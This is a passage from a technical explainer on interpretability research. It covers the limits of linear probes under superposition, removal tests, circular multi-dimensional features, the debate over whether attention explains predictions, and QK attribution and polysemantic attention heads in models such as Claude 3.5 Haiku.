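The limit of one half applies to recovering the feature's value. Most probes only classify a feature as on or off, and they do this by applying a threshold to the weighted sum, which is a nonlinear step. A probe that reports feature 1 whenever h exceeds 0.5 is wrong only when both features are on, which happens on one input in 10,000 at p = 0.01. A linear regression would therefore explain half the variance on the same activations where a linear classifier would be nearly perfect. A report that a property "is not linearly decodable" means little unless it gives the score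 it is based on.

### How wide a layer has to be

For larger codes, the question is how many dimensions m a layer needs for d features of which at most k are active at once. Compressed sensing, the mathematical theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, answers it for nonlinear decoders. A method called basis pursuit considers all lists of feature values that would produce the observed vector h and picks the list whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With well-chosen directions, it recovers every pattern of at most k active features exactly, at a width of the order of

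k log(d/k)

Garg and colleagues ask the same question for linear decoders. They want one fixed probe vector per feature, with an error below ε on every pattern of at most k features with values between −1 and 1. They prove that a width of the order of k² log d is enough, and that the width must be at least of the order of

(k² / log k) log(d/k)

The sufficient width comes from choosing the directions at random and using each feature's own direction as its probe vector. If every pair of directions has an inner product below ε/k in absolute value, then k active features together cause less than k · ε/k = ε of interference. Random directions meet this condition once the width is on the order of (k/ε)² log d, which explains the square in the sufficient width.

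Garg and colleagues prove that no construction can avoid the square (up to the factor log k) by examining the table of all inner products between probe vectors and feature directions. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the other entries are interference. The table has d rows and columns but a rank of at most m. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a low-rank matrix with ones on the diagonal must have a large entry off the diagonal. The same holds for every sufficiently large subset of the features, so large entries must be common. By a counting argument from graph theory, some probe vector then has at least 2k interfering features, each contributing more than ε/k in absolute value. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so an input with only k of those same-sign features on makes the probe's reading wrong by more than ε.

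Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, evaluate both formulas for a million features with 100 active at once. Using natural logarithms, they get

nonlinear: 100 × log(10,000) ≈ 920

linear: (10,000 / log 100) × log(10,000) ≈ 20,000

They observe that a typical transformer's hidden size of 4,096 is well above the smaller number and far below the larger one. However, the theorems give only orders of growth, with unknown constants in front, and this comparison sets those constants to 1. The calculation shows a ratio of k/log k between the two numbers, or about 22 for 100 active features, but it doesn't give thresholds that can be compared with a real model.

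The constants can matter a great deal. They are explicit in the random construction, where the proof guarantees success for an error of 0.5 only at a width of about 2.2 million, more than the million dimensions needed to give every feature its own. The lower bound doesn't cover this case because Garg and colleagues prove it for errors above √5 · k^1.5 / √d, which is about 2.2 here, and always guessing zero gives an error of at most 1. They focus mainly on cases where k is of the order of log d, which is about 14 for a million features.

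According to a corollary by Garg and colleagues, adding a bias and a ReLU to each probe doesn't lower the order of the required width, and neither does asking only for a yes or no. The corollary applies to probes that must give the right answer on every allowed pattern of active features. In the smallest case, a cutoff or a ReLU fixed nearly everything because the pattern it still got wrong, with both features on, was rare.

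The rare patterns may not matter much for ordinary text. With random directions, much of the interference cancels out on a typical input, and a linear readout followed by a threshold can usually identify the active features if there are at most on the order of m/log d of them. For m = 4,096 dimensions and d = 1 million features, that is about 300, again with the constant set to 1. The quadratic bound rules out a guarantee that linear probes work on inputs chosen to be difficult or on those that happen to combine many interfering features, but it is not a reason to expect them to fail on typical inputs.

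In their later paper *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) no longer require linear access. They assume that the model adds features linearly and that some function, not necessarily linear, recovers them. To guarantee recovery, they require any combination of at most 2k feature directions, with positive or negative weights, to keep at least a fixed fraction of its length. If two different patterns of at most k features gave the same activation vector, their difference would be a combination of at most 2k directions with length zero, which the condition excludes. Under this version of the hypothesis, a linear probe could fail on a feature that the layer stores and a nonlinear function could recover.

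### Combinations missing from the training data

A probe can fail on new combinations of features even in a small code. For example, a probe for A in the three-feature layout might be trained only on inputs with at most one feature on, at strength 1. On these inputs, the readout of A is 1 when A is on, −0.5 when B or C is on, and 0 when nothing is on. The natural threshold is 0.5, halfway between 0 and 1, and it classifies all of these inputs correctly. The table shows how the probe does on inputs it was not trained on.

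| Features on | Readout of A | Cut at 0.5 | Cut at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | 1 | found | found |
| A at 1, B at 1.2 | 0.4 | missed | found |
| A at 1, B at 1.7 | 0.15 | missed | missed |
| A at 1, B at 2 | 0 | missed | missed |
| B at 1, C at 1 | −1 | correctly "off" | correctly "off" |

Lowering the cut to 0.2 fixes the case where B is 1.2. Any cut above zero avoids false alarms, because the readout is never positive without A. But once the combined strength of B and C reaches twice that of A, the readout is zero or negative, and no cut can separate these inputs from those without A.

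Different weights would not help either. Suppose at most two features are on, at any strengths, and measure angles from direction A. Inputs with A on then fill the angles between −120° and 120°, while inputs without A fill the wedge from 120° to 240°. A straight line leaves at most 180° on one side, so no linear probe can put all the inputs with A on the same side and keep the others out. A nonlinear decoder can separate them by checking whether the activation vector lies in the wedge between B and C, which takes only two weighted sums joined by "or".

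In the space of the features themselves, a threshold on one coordinate separates "A is on" from "A is off". Barin-Pacela and colleagues describe how squeezing many features into fewer dimensions folds that space, so the boundary between them may no longer be straight. The boundary can still look straight on a limited set of feature combinations, so a linear probe can be highly accurate on held-out examples of the same kind and still fail on other combinations.

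They found such failures in artificial data, where they could withhold chosen combinations from training. No public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so we don't know how often probes on real language models fail this way. Based on the geometry, failures seem more likely when feature strengths vary widely. If each of the three features is either off or on at strength 1, and at most two are on at once, the readout when A is on is never below 0.5 and a cut at 0.2 is always right. In that case, adding some pairs to the training data would fix the problem.

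### A probe that learns something else

A probe's success may reflect its own training more than the model's representation. Hewitt and Liang's 2019 control tasks test for one way this can happen, by giving each distinct word a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word has which label. Hewitt and Liang found that probes then popular for testing grammatical knowledge also did well on random labels. These probes therefore had low selectivity, which is the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control task.

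One response is to use simpler probes, usually linear ones, because they have less capacity to memorise. But under superposition, a linear probe can miss a feature that a slightly stronger decoder would find. A control task with random labels can help check whether a stronger probe is memorising. If a probe with one hidden layer predicts the real labels much better than a linear probe does, but still fails on the random ones, memorisation is unlikely to explain its advantage. The probe could still itself be computing the property from simpler features, which the control task cannot detect.

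A control task also doesn't reveal that a probe has learned a correlated property. Barin-Pacela and colleagues consider training data in which feature 1 occurs with feature 2, and feature 2 with feature 3, but 1 and 3 never occur together. Suppose every training input contains one of these two pairs. A probe for feature 1 could get every answer right by checking that feature 3 is absent, but it would fail when 1 and 3 appeared together. It would still have high selectivity, because the absence of feature 3 doesn't help predict random labels. This can happen even in a layer without overlap. Testing the probe on combinations that break the correlation would expose the shortcut, but in a layer with overlap, the probe could also fail because of the geometry. Retraining the probe with the missing combination included can distinguish the two causes. If the shortcut was the only problem, a linear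 probe will now succeed.

Removal tests check whether the model uses the property. Using amnesic probing, a removal test, Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the model's predictions depended on the property. Antverg and Belinkov's results on single coordinates are consistent with this.

Overlap complicates removal tests because a probe vector and a feature direction can differ. Return to "cat" at (1, 0) and "happy" at (0.6, 0.8), with the exact probe vector (1, −0.75) for "cat". Removing the component along this probe vector leaves "happy" unchanged but turns "cat" into

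(1, 0) − 0.64 × (1, −0.75) = (0.36, 0.48) = 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8)

An input about a cat now has the same activation vector as a moderately happy input. If the model's output changes, the cause may be the loss of "cat" or the false "happy". Removing the component along the feature direction (1, 0) works much better here. It removes "cat" and changes "happy" to (0, 0.8), for which the exact "happy" probe vector still returns 1.

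So the best vector for detecting a property can be the wrong one to delete. An alternative is the average activation vector with the property minus the average without it. If the property is independent of all other features, this difference estimates the direction along which the model writes it. In real text, the property is usually at least slightly correlated with other features, so the difference also includes parts of those features. Deleting even the right direction can harm features that overlap with it if later layers cannot adjust how they read them, as with B and C in the three-feature layout.

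### Features with several dimensions

A probe vector describes a single direction, but some features seem to need two or more dimensions. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Otherwise, the feature is irreducible. The latitude and longitude of a place name, for example, might be independent parts of a reducible feature. A feature with a separate direction for each breed of dog is also reducible, because those directions are never active together.

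To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped similar directions learned by sparse autoencoders. They then rebuilt the activation vectors from one group at a time and examined the resulting clouds of points. In both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months each lay on a circle in the correct order. In GPT-2, so did the years of the twentieth century.

They also scored how close each cloud came to being reducible. For the weekdays in GPT-2, the two axes still shared an estimated 0.95 bits of information after the rotation that made them most nearly independent. The narrow band that caught the most points contained about 48% of them. A high share would have suggested parts that are rarely active together. On both scores, the weekdays were among the least reducible of all the groups. Reducibility is a matter of degree here, though, and real data need not satisfy either half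 of the definition exactly.

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to answer questions that require counting forward through the days or months. When Engels and colleagues moved a model's hidden state along the circle, its answer changed as expected from the new position. This is much stronger evidence than a picture of a circle, because it shows that the circle affects the model's answer.

A linear probe can still identify a day when the days lie on a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 and the probe vector is Monday's position, the probe outputs 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and negative values for the other days, so a threshold of 0.8 identifies Monday. A probe limited to the plane of the circle would mistake a Tuesday at strength 1.7 for Monday, because it would output 1.06. But in GPT-2 the strongest axis of the weekday group tracks strength,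 which makes the whole figure more like a cone. A probe that also uses this axis can compare the output from the plane with the strength and still tell the days apart.

A linear probe cannot separate Monday and Thursday from the other five days, because a straight cut through the circle in this plane can only separate one run of consecutive days from the rest. A removal test that deletes Monday's direction also affects the other days. It sends Monday to the centre, as intended, but flattens the other six days onto a line. Tuesday ends up at 0.78 on that line and Wednesday at 0.97, less than half their former distance apart. If the model then got worse at counting days, a researcher might attribute the failure to the loss of "Monday" when it came from damage to the whole circle.

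The first version of the study, *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), set off a debate about whether circles contradict the linear representation hypothesis. Chris Olah of Anthropic replied in *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the hypothesis had combined two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. He considered the second more important. On his account, a representation is linear if features combine by addition and a stronger feature is a longer vector. A circle can meet both conditions, with each point on it marking a ray from the origin. Engels and colleagues agree in the later version, which describes their features as linear in that each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and as non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

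Olah also pointed out that a property named in advance, as in probing, still has a direction, so a linear probe works for someone who asks only about Monday. But an analyst who trained seven separate probes might infer seven overlapping features and treat the overlap as interference, when it reflects the order of the week. Olah proposed continuity as a way to decide between the two descriptions. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, the points between the days also have a meaning. Engels and colleagues report that the weekday circle in Mistral 7B does reflect a continuous notion of time.

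## What does an attention map leave out?

Neuron activations and probes describe one token position at a time. An attention map shows how strongly a head attends from one position to another, but it doesn't show which properties of the two tokens produced a high weight, what information the head copied, or whether that information changed the output.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an attention head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that responds to rhyme. From the word "gleam", the head attends to the line break after "dream" earlier in the poem. The attention map would look the same if the head simply linked the ends of lines. An analysis of the features at the two positions suggests that the head matches sounds. A feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line, active at "gleam", matches a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head copies the line break,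 which makes another line break more likely as the next token.

The labels on an attention map can also mislead. Each row and column is labeled with a token, but the head reads the vector at that position, which usually already contains information about other tokens. Mareček and Rosa (2019) warned of this in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, where they looked for signs of grammar in translation models. They added that the next feed-forward block may mix a head's output with that of other heads, or not use it.

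Attention can also be nearly the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines prompts that forbid a model to use a certain word. Among the prompts that produced most of the failures, the average attention weight on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it complied. The average weight on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These figures are averages over heads, so they could hide a difference in a few heads.

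### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers argued about attention weights for years before they had good tools for the QK circuit. The best-known exchange concerned an older design, in which a recurrent network called a BiLSTM reads a text in both directions and produces one vector h_t per word. A single attention layer averages these vectors with weights α_t, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction:

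ŷ = σ(θ · Σ_t α_t h_t)

where θ holds the final layer's weights. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

Jain and Wallace measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On movie reviews, τ averaged 0.37 between attention weights and gradients (how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in each word), and about 0.30 between attention weights and the effect of leaving a word out. On newsgroup posts about sport, agreement with gradients was only 0.08 to 0.13. When they replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets.

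For its second test, "Attention is not Explanation" searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01, and often found them. In one negative review, the model had put most of its attention on "waste", but the prediction was the same with the attention on "was". Hospital records of diabetes patients were an exception. A few words in those records strongly indicate the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

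Jain and Wallace suspected that the encoder allows different attention weights to give similar predictions, because a BiLSTM can spread information about every word across all the vectors. If the vectors for two words, h₁ and h₂, are nearly equal, the weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) produce nearly the same average. Heatmaps of these weights over the original words look very different, even though the final layer receives nearly the same input.

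Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but objected to their search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen those weights separately for each text, whereas a trained model computes its weights with parameters it learned together with all its others. A yes-or-no classifier also reduces a review of some 179 words to a single number, so many weightings can be expected to lead to the same one. Finding a second explanation does not make the first one false.

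They ran stricter tests. On two news datasets, replacing the learned weights with equal weights barely lowered the score (from 0.964 to 0.960 F1 on one of them), so those datasets could not help answer the question. On four others, they trained a second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, though the attention differed less from the original than it had in the search that changed the weights for each text separately. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context, and measured how well it classified the texts.

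| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Movie sentences | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on every dataset, while the imitating model's weights did worse than equal weights on both sets of film texts. So the original weights do contain information about which words matter. On the anemia records the two did equally well, but there the imitating model had stayed closer to the original. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention is an explanation depends on the kind of explanation someone wants. Attention can give an account that is plausible to a person, but they agree that the alternative weights are a reason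 for caution about treating it as a faithful account of the model's computation. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later tried to train such imitating models for question answering and for inference between sentences, and could not get clearly different attention. Alternatives may therefore be easy to find largely because the earlier tasks were yes-or-no classification.

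Neither side tested transformers, which have many attention layers with several heads each. Both sides also asked only whether the words with high attention weights mattered. Even if those words clearly did matter, we still wouldn't know what the model had matched on or what it had copied.

### Weighting by length and rolling out the layers

Two repairs from 2020 keep the map but correct its numbers. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) starts from the fact that a head adds up vectors, not weights. Token s contributes A(t, s) W_O v_s to the output at token t, and the proposed measure is the length of this vector:

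‖A(t, s) W_O v_s‖

A token with a weight of 0.9 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2. Accounting for vector length matters because a high weight can mean a head is idle. A head's weights have to add up to one, and *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) reports that heads normally put their weight on the first token of the text when they have nothing useful to add.

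However, a vector's length doesn't show what information it carries. Two contributions of equal length may carry different information, such as the language of a text and the tense of a verb, or they may point in opposite directions and cancel. A long vector may also lie along directions that no later layer uses.

The other repair, attention rollout, deals with depth. If token 3 attends to token 2 in the second layer, and token 2 attended to token 1 in the first, then information from token 1 may have reached token 3 without appearing in the second layer's map. Rollout averages the heads in each layer, mixes in the identity matrix I to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

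Ā_ℓ = ½(A_ℓ + I)

R = Ā_L ⋯ Ā₂ Ā₁

Suppose all the weights in this example are 1 and token 3 attended to itself in the first layer. Rollout then attributes one quarter of token 3's final vector to token 1, one quarter to token 2 and one half to token 3. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced rollout and a variant, attention flow, that treats the attention weights as capacities in a network of pipes. Both methods matched gradients and the effect of blanking out a word more closely than raw attention did. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that these two measures came from the same model and that the methods were compared only with raw attention.

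Rollout assumes, as *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) puts it, that the identities of the input tokens combine linearly according to the attention weights. This leaves out the MLP blocks and everything the OV circuits do. If one head attends fully to token A and copies nothing, while another attends fully to token B and copies a name, averaging their attention still gives A and B half the weight each. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) builds on the method but uses words such as "influence" only for what the rollout matrix encodes, not for the exact evolution of the hidden states.

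Both repairs also take the attention pattern as given. To find out why a head attended to a token, an analyst has to examine the score that enters the softmax.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

The score is a product of two linear maps, so it splits into parts much as an activation vector does. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, call the result QK attribution. Others had used the idea before them, though in less depth. Without biases and normalisation, the score of token s for token t is

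S(t, s) = (W_Q h_t) · (W_K h_s) / √d_head = h_tᵀ W_QK h_s / √d_head

where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K. This expression is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in h_t for a fixed h_s and linear in h_s for a fixed h_t. Now write each vector as a sum of features and a remainder, h = Σ_i f_i w_i + r. Multiplying out gives

S(t, s) = Σ_i Σ_j f_i(t) f_j(s) (w_iᵀ W_QK w_j) / √d_head + terms that contain a remainder

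Each term in the double sum corresponds to one pair of features, i on the query side and j on the key side. A term is large if both features are strongly active and the head's weights connect their directions. With 50 active features on each side, there are 2,500 terms, which the analyst ranks by size.

Suppose token s has a score of 4 and two rival tokens have scores of 2. Its attention weight is

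e⁴ / (e⁴ + 2e²) = 54.6 / 69.4 = 0.79

The attention weight on token s is 0.79 whether one pair of query and key features contributes the whole score of 4 or two pairs contribute 2.5 and 1.5. Removing a feature from the key side of token s, while leaving the other tokens' scores unchanged, would affect the weight differently in the two cases.

| Pairs behind the score of 4 | Pair removed | New score | New weight |
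|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2.5 and 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.23 |
| 2.5 and 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.45 |

An analyst who knows only one of the two pairs would predict the attention correctly on many inputs and be surprised by the rest.

The split into feature pairs applies to a token's score and not to its attention weight, which also depends on the other tokens' scores. Suppose three tokens have scores of 6, 3 and 0. The second receives 5% of the attention. If the first is missing from the text, the second receives 95%, although its score and the feature pairs that produce it are unchanged. A head can therefore carry out a rule such as "attend to a name if there is one, otherwise to a pronoun" through competition between scores alone. Luger and colleagues point out that studying one pair of tokens at a time can't reveal such rules. A pair of features that adds the same amount to every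 token's score has no effect on the attention pattern, however large that amount is. Kamath and colleagues can also compute the attributions for the competing tokens, but they have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter.

Many models also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on the tokens' positions, and this positional information isn't in the residual stream. The derivation above covers only attention without this rotation, though Kamath and colleagues expect the idea to extend to the common variants.

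QK attribution explains the pattern but not what passes along it. For that, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much a head contributes to the link between a source feature i at token s and a target feature j at token t in the next layer:

f_j(t) · f_i(s) · (w_jᵀ W_O W_V w_i) · A(t, s)

The third factor measures how well the OV circuit turns the source direction into the target direction, and the last factor is the value shown in the attention map. With both tools, an analyst can find the heads responsible for a link and then investigate why they attended where they did.

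### Aunt Sally and the multiple-choice question

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features from sparse autoencoders they had trained on the residual stream of every layer. One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continued with "Sally". This is an example of induction, in which a model repeats what followed an earlier occurrence of the same word. Anthropic had treated attention patterns as fixed in its earlier circuit diagrams, so for this prompt the diagrams showed only that information about "Sally" had moved from the first mention to the end of the prompt.

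In the heads that carry this information, the token "Sally" scores higher because of a general match for names and a second match specific to the names of aunts and uncles. The second match is possible because earlier heads copied information from "Aunt" to the "Sally" position. In those earlier heads, features for a first name match features for a title before a name, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.".

To test the account, the researchers scaled down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where the selected heads compute their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. This is good evidence that the match causes the behaviour, because the rest of the model could still use the features. But the researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, intervening on fewer than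 half as many was enough, so they suspect that later heads compensate when some heads stop attending to "Sally". Switching off one head and seeing no change would therefore prove little about that head.

The separate matches are easier to see with a longer name. When the prompt contains "Aunt Mary Sue", the model continues a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Features for "Mary" match features for the token after "Mary", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. Pairing a feature from one match with a feature from the other contributes little, so the two matches add to the score separately, as in the example with 2.5 and 1.5.

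In the second prompt, the model has to choose the year World War II ended from 1776, 1945 and 1865, labelled A, B and C. It answers "B", and the older diagrams showed only a link from the letter B to the answer. QK attribution shows that the heads behind this link respond to "correct answer" features on the key side. Part of the score comes from the query side's constant bias term, so these heads favour correct answers in any context. A feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question strengthens the preference. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features on option B's tokens and added them to those of A or C. They report that the model's choice changed in line with the mechanism. How the model recognises 1945 as correct is less clear, because much of the relevant signal was in the part of the activations that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct.

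In another case, the answer depends on which heads attend. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" if the two fit, and another group does so if they don't. They had expected the model to work out the banana's colour first and then compare. When they attend, the two groups write different features, which lead to "Yes" or "No". Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads moved attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". An average over heads, as in rollout, could look much the same for both questions.

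These are a few prompts from one model, chosen because the earlier diagrams had failed on them. They show that the method can find a mechanism and that the mechanism can hold up when tested with an intervention, but not how often the method succeeds.

### A feature that the tokens do not show

Luger and colleagues give the clearest example of an attention map that can't be understood without features. A head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku attends mostly between places, people and teams, but the pattern seemed odd. It attended from the basketball team "Knicks" to the player Jason Kidd but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. In another text, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

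The Kidd example suggested that the head avoids things that belong together. To test this, the researchers generated 185 sentences that each place five cities in one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other. A head with no preference would do this in about 20%.

The head's weights show how. The researchers subtracted the average over all countries from the head's query vector for each country, and did the same for the key vectors of cities. The cosine similarity between a country's query and the keys of its own cities averaged −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, before the head's matrices act on it, a country and its own cities have a similarity of +0.17, so the head reverses a relation that a probe on the stream would find. The foreign city seems to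 get the highest score because the country's own cities score low, not because anything specific raises its score. A list of the feature pairs between the country and the foreign city might therefore contain nothing of interest.

The text with "Ivory" is about a trip to Zambia. Luger and colleagues ran QK attribution from "Ivory" to "a" and found that the strongest pair joined a feature for Ivory Coast at "Ivory" to one for Zambia at "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they replaced it with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, the attention was 0.10.

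The Zambian feature at "a" comes from an earlier word in the text, "chikumbuso", which is the name of a Zambian charity. Luger and colleagues looked for heads that attend from "a" to that word and found one in an earlier layer that writes Zambian features at "a". The later head reads them there. Anyone looking only at the tokens would see attention from part of a country's name to an indefinite article and would probably dismiss it as noise.

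When the other 51 African countries replaced Ivory Coast, the median attention to "a" was 0.27, clearly more than for Zambia but far less than the 0.87 for Ivory Coast. Avoidance of the same country therefore explains the low values but not the very high one. Luger and colleagues also say that many of the head's strongest examples don't fit the pattern, and some aren't about places at all. They think they have isolated one part of what the head does.

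### Looking for matches without a dictionary

All these analyses depend on the features they use. If the autoencoder has no feature for the property that a head matches on, the match appears in the terms that include a remainder, or is attributed to a related feature.

Franco and Crovella avoid this by taking the directions from the head itself. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts, here W_QK = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ, and the score (before division by √d_head) becomes

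Σ_k σ_k (h_t · u_k)(v_k · h_s)

A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms. On a task of completing sentences with the right name, 20 or fewer terms usually accounted for the score, and often just two or three did, though which ones depended on the input. The terms are unlabeled, and the directions u_k are perpendicular to each other by construction, as are the v_k. Features with overlapping directions therefore cannot each match a different u_k or v_k, so one term may combine several features.

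Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that the analyst names, but they need neither a dictionary nor any training. Their method has three steps:

1. For each query q, take one key that matches it in the property and one that does not, with everything else held constant.
2. Average the matrix q kᵀ over the matching pairs and over the others, and subtract the second average from the first.
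3. Apply the singular value decomposition to the difference. The number of sizeable singular values estimates how many dimensions the head uses for the property, and the singular vectors give the directions in query space and key space.

In the smallest case, queries and keys have two coordinates, each randomly +1 or −1, and the property is the first coordinate, so a pair matches when the first coordinates are equal. The product of the first coordinates is 1 for matching pairs and −1 for the others, while products involving a second coordinate average to zero. Subtracting the average for the other pairs from the average for matching pairs gives a matrix with 2 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. This matrix has rank one and correctly points along the first axis.

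Lee and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. Some heads in these models select the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. Each of the five categories tested in Llama took up one dimension. When the researchers swapped this five-dimensional part of the keys between a fruit and an animal, much of the attention moved from the fruit to the animal. Swapping five random dimensions moved far less. Some attention stayed on the fruit after the first swap, so these heads must also match on something else.

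Another set of prompts places objects in boxes and asks which box holds the jam, for example. The heads that find the right box match on both the object's place in the order of mention, which takes up two or three dimensions, and its identity, which takes up nine or ten. Swapping either part between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. The researchers could also divide each score into an order part, an identity part and an unexplained remainder. In one example, the order part favoured a wrong box, an error that could be easy to miss in the final attention weights. If the order and identity directions overlap, however, the division depends on which part the analyst removes first.

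The method finds only what researchers choose to look for, and it can fail when representations overlap within the head. Lee and colleagues tested it on single heads trained to find the item that matches a request on two made-up properties. As long as the two properties together had fewer dimensions than the head, the method recovered the correct number of dimensions for each. Beyond that, the head stored the properties in superposition and the estimates became unreliable, although heads trained with on-or-off properties still solved the task with 99% accuracy. They leave open how often this happens in real language models.

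## Can one attention head do several jobs, or several heads share one?

Luger and colleagues could explain only part of the behavior of the head that links countries and foreign cities. A single head may be the wrong unit to explain. It may do several unrelated jobs (polysemanticity), or one job may be spread over several heads that also do other things (attention superposition). In neurons the two problems usually occur together, but a head can be polysemantic without any superposition.

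### What a head can write and a neuron cannot

A neuron with activation a adds the vector a · w to the residual stream, where w is the neuron's column of W_out. Only a depends on the input. If the neuron activates at strength 1 on both Korean text and academic citations, it adds w in both cases, so this vector alone does not distinguish them for later layers. Luger and colleagues argue that other neurons must then disambiguate the two, and that this is superposition by definition.

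A head's output at token t is a sum of terms A(t, s) W_O W_V h_s, and the direction of each term depends on what the head reads at token s. The matrix W_O W_V can have a rank as high as the head's width, so the head can write in dozens of perpendicular directions. Suppose a head copies digits into the direction (1, 0) and word stems into (0, 1). A later neuron with weights (1, 0) responds to the digit and not to the stem, so the head can do both jobs without interference, and no other head is needed to separate them. Interference arises if the head's jobs require more directions than it has, or if other heads write along the same ones.

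The argument about neurons has exceptions. In January 2024, Anthropic researchers described a neuron that responded to "it's", to "and/" and to phrases like "many of". No other neuron separated these cases, but the model could distinguish them by combining the neuron's output with information already in the residual stream. In a second model, the researchers removed the path that lets the residual stream bypass the MLP block. One neuron in that model activated weakly on personal pronouns and strongly on the "m" in "diplomacy". The model predicted words such as "was" when the activation was low and "acy" when it was high. Both models had one layer and were trained to have very sparse activations, so such neurons may be rare in other models.

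### Three jobs in one head

The clearest polysemantic head so far is in an early layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic researchers already knew it as a "line width" head, which attends from one line break to the previous one and helps the model work out how long the line is. When Luger and colleagues looked at its attention on a broad range of text, they found two more behaviours. The tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second to the first. It also attends between parts of long words, for instance from "ability" to "interpret".

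Tokens that look different to a person can have similar vectors inside the head, so the three behaviours might be one. To check, the researchers collected the head's query, key and output vectors for the token pairs with the largest outputs. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three sets, the behaviours formed separate clusters within the first few components. The researchers labelled the behaviours using simple rules about tokens, not the PCA.

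This makes it fairly certain that the head is polysemantic, though PCA can also separate vectors along directions that don't affect the attention scores. A more direct test would be to build three heads, each with one of the behaviours, and check whether together they reproduce the original. Nobody has reported doing this for the line-width head. Luger and colleagues also haven't determined whether superposition is involved.

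The researchers could not always predict a behaviour they had found. For individual years, QK attribution paired a feature for the token "1" with a feature for the three-digit ending, which suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. But when they tried one year after another in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the attributions had shown this limit. An attribution explains the score of one pair of tokens, and a rule that fits many pairs can still fail on others.

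### One job that looks like several

Another head in the same model helps select the answer to multiple-choice questions, but its top-activating examples contain no such questions. The head was also active in a function that classifies sentiment and in a dialogue between two speakers. Each case involves different query and key features, and the multiple-choice query feature is never active together with the sentiment key feature. Someone who counted the feature pairs would conclude that the head has many jobs.

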